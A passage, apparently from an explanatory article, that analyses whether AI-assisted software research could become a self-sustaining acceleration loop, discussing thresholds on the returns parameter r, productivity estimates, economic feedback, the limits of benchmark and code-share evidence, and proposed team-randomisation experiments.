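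They compared this with models released between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, whose scores rose by 16 points. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a 4-fold benefit at the end, as Anthropic's staff had estimated. A 4-fold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, at which the same rise would have increased research effort almost 12-fold. They conclude that the feedback was not strong enough to sustain itself over that period.

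They think the 4-fold figure is very probably too high. If the true gain was 2-fold (the upper end of METR's survey), the loop returned only about 4% per point. Even the correct figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because a laboratory's progress also depends on experiments, which need chips.

However, the result also depends heavily on r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and a genuine 4-fold gain would pass it. The average may also hide a recent change. If AI had made research only 1.2 times as productive by the halfway point, and the rest of the 4-fold gain came in the last 8 points, the second half would have returned 15% per point, which is the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration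 in the near future.

Such an acceleration could still be temporary or narrow. AI might rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, such as the speed of a program, and then stall on the rest, as the AlphaEvolve example suggests. Some programs also have little room to get faster. For example, one that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed.

AI could also become much better at improving AI without improving nearly as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think that near-term acceleration is more likely in such easily checked work, including software and mathematics, than across the whole economy.

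However, their calculation leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, people and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the strengths of the software and economic loops add together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6, the economic loops would need to add only a little more than 0.4 to bring the total above 1. The economic loops would be slower, because companies have to build chip factories and power stations, and they would depend on investors and governments allowing that construction.

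### Why more code and higher scores aren't enough

The share of code that AI writes measures effort, whereas r compares results with effort. Suppose a laboratory's real research effort grows 8-fold in two years because AI writes most of its programs, but its software keeps improving 3-fold a year. The software has then improved 9-fold in total, which gives an r of about 1.06. If effort had grown only 4-fold, r would be about 1.6. So when progress stays the same, more AI work implies a lower r. The number of lines is also a poor measure of effort, since a program can be long without being useful.

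Fast-rising benchmark scores don't show that r is above 1 either, because scores also rise when laboratories spend more on chips, staff and data. More than half of the growth in METR's time horizon seems to have come from computing power. Similarly, chip density kept doubling only with ever more research. Burtsev adds that a steady trend can't rule out amplification, because just above the threshold it starts so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

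The most useful measurement would track, year by year, how much computing leading models need to reach a fixed level of performance, and compare the improvement with the growth in all research inputs. Outsiders can't currently do this well because they have little information about how much computing laboratories have used to train their models since 2024, and none about what laboratories spend on running AI systems for research.

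Even a good estimate of r would describe only what happens once AI can do the research. To find out how close that is, a laboratory could randomly assign more AI labour to some teams and more chips to others, then compare their progress. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

A laboratory could also randomly assign teams to older and newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher than Opus 4.7 on Epoch's index, so the trial would have to detect a difference in research output of about 15%. If the output of similar teams typically varied by 50%, that would take around 180 teams with each model, which is more than most laboratories could spare. For models 8 points apart, the trial would have to detect a more than threefold difference, and a few dozen teams would probably be enough.
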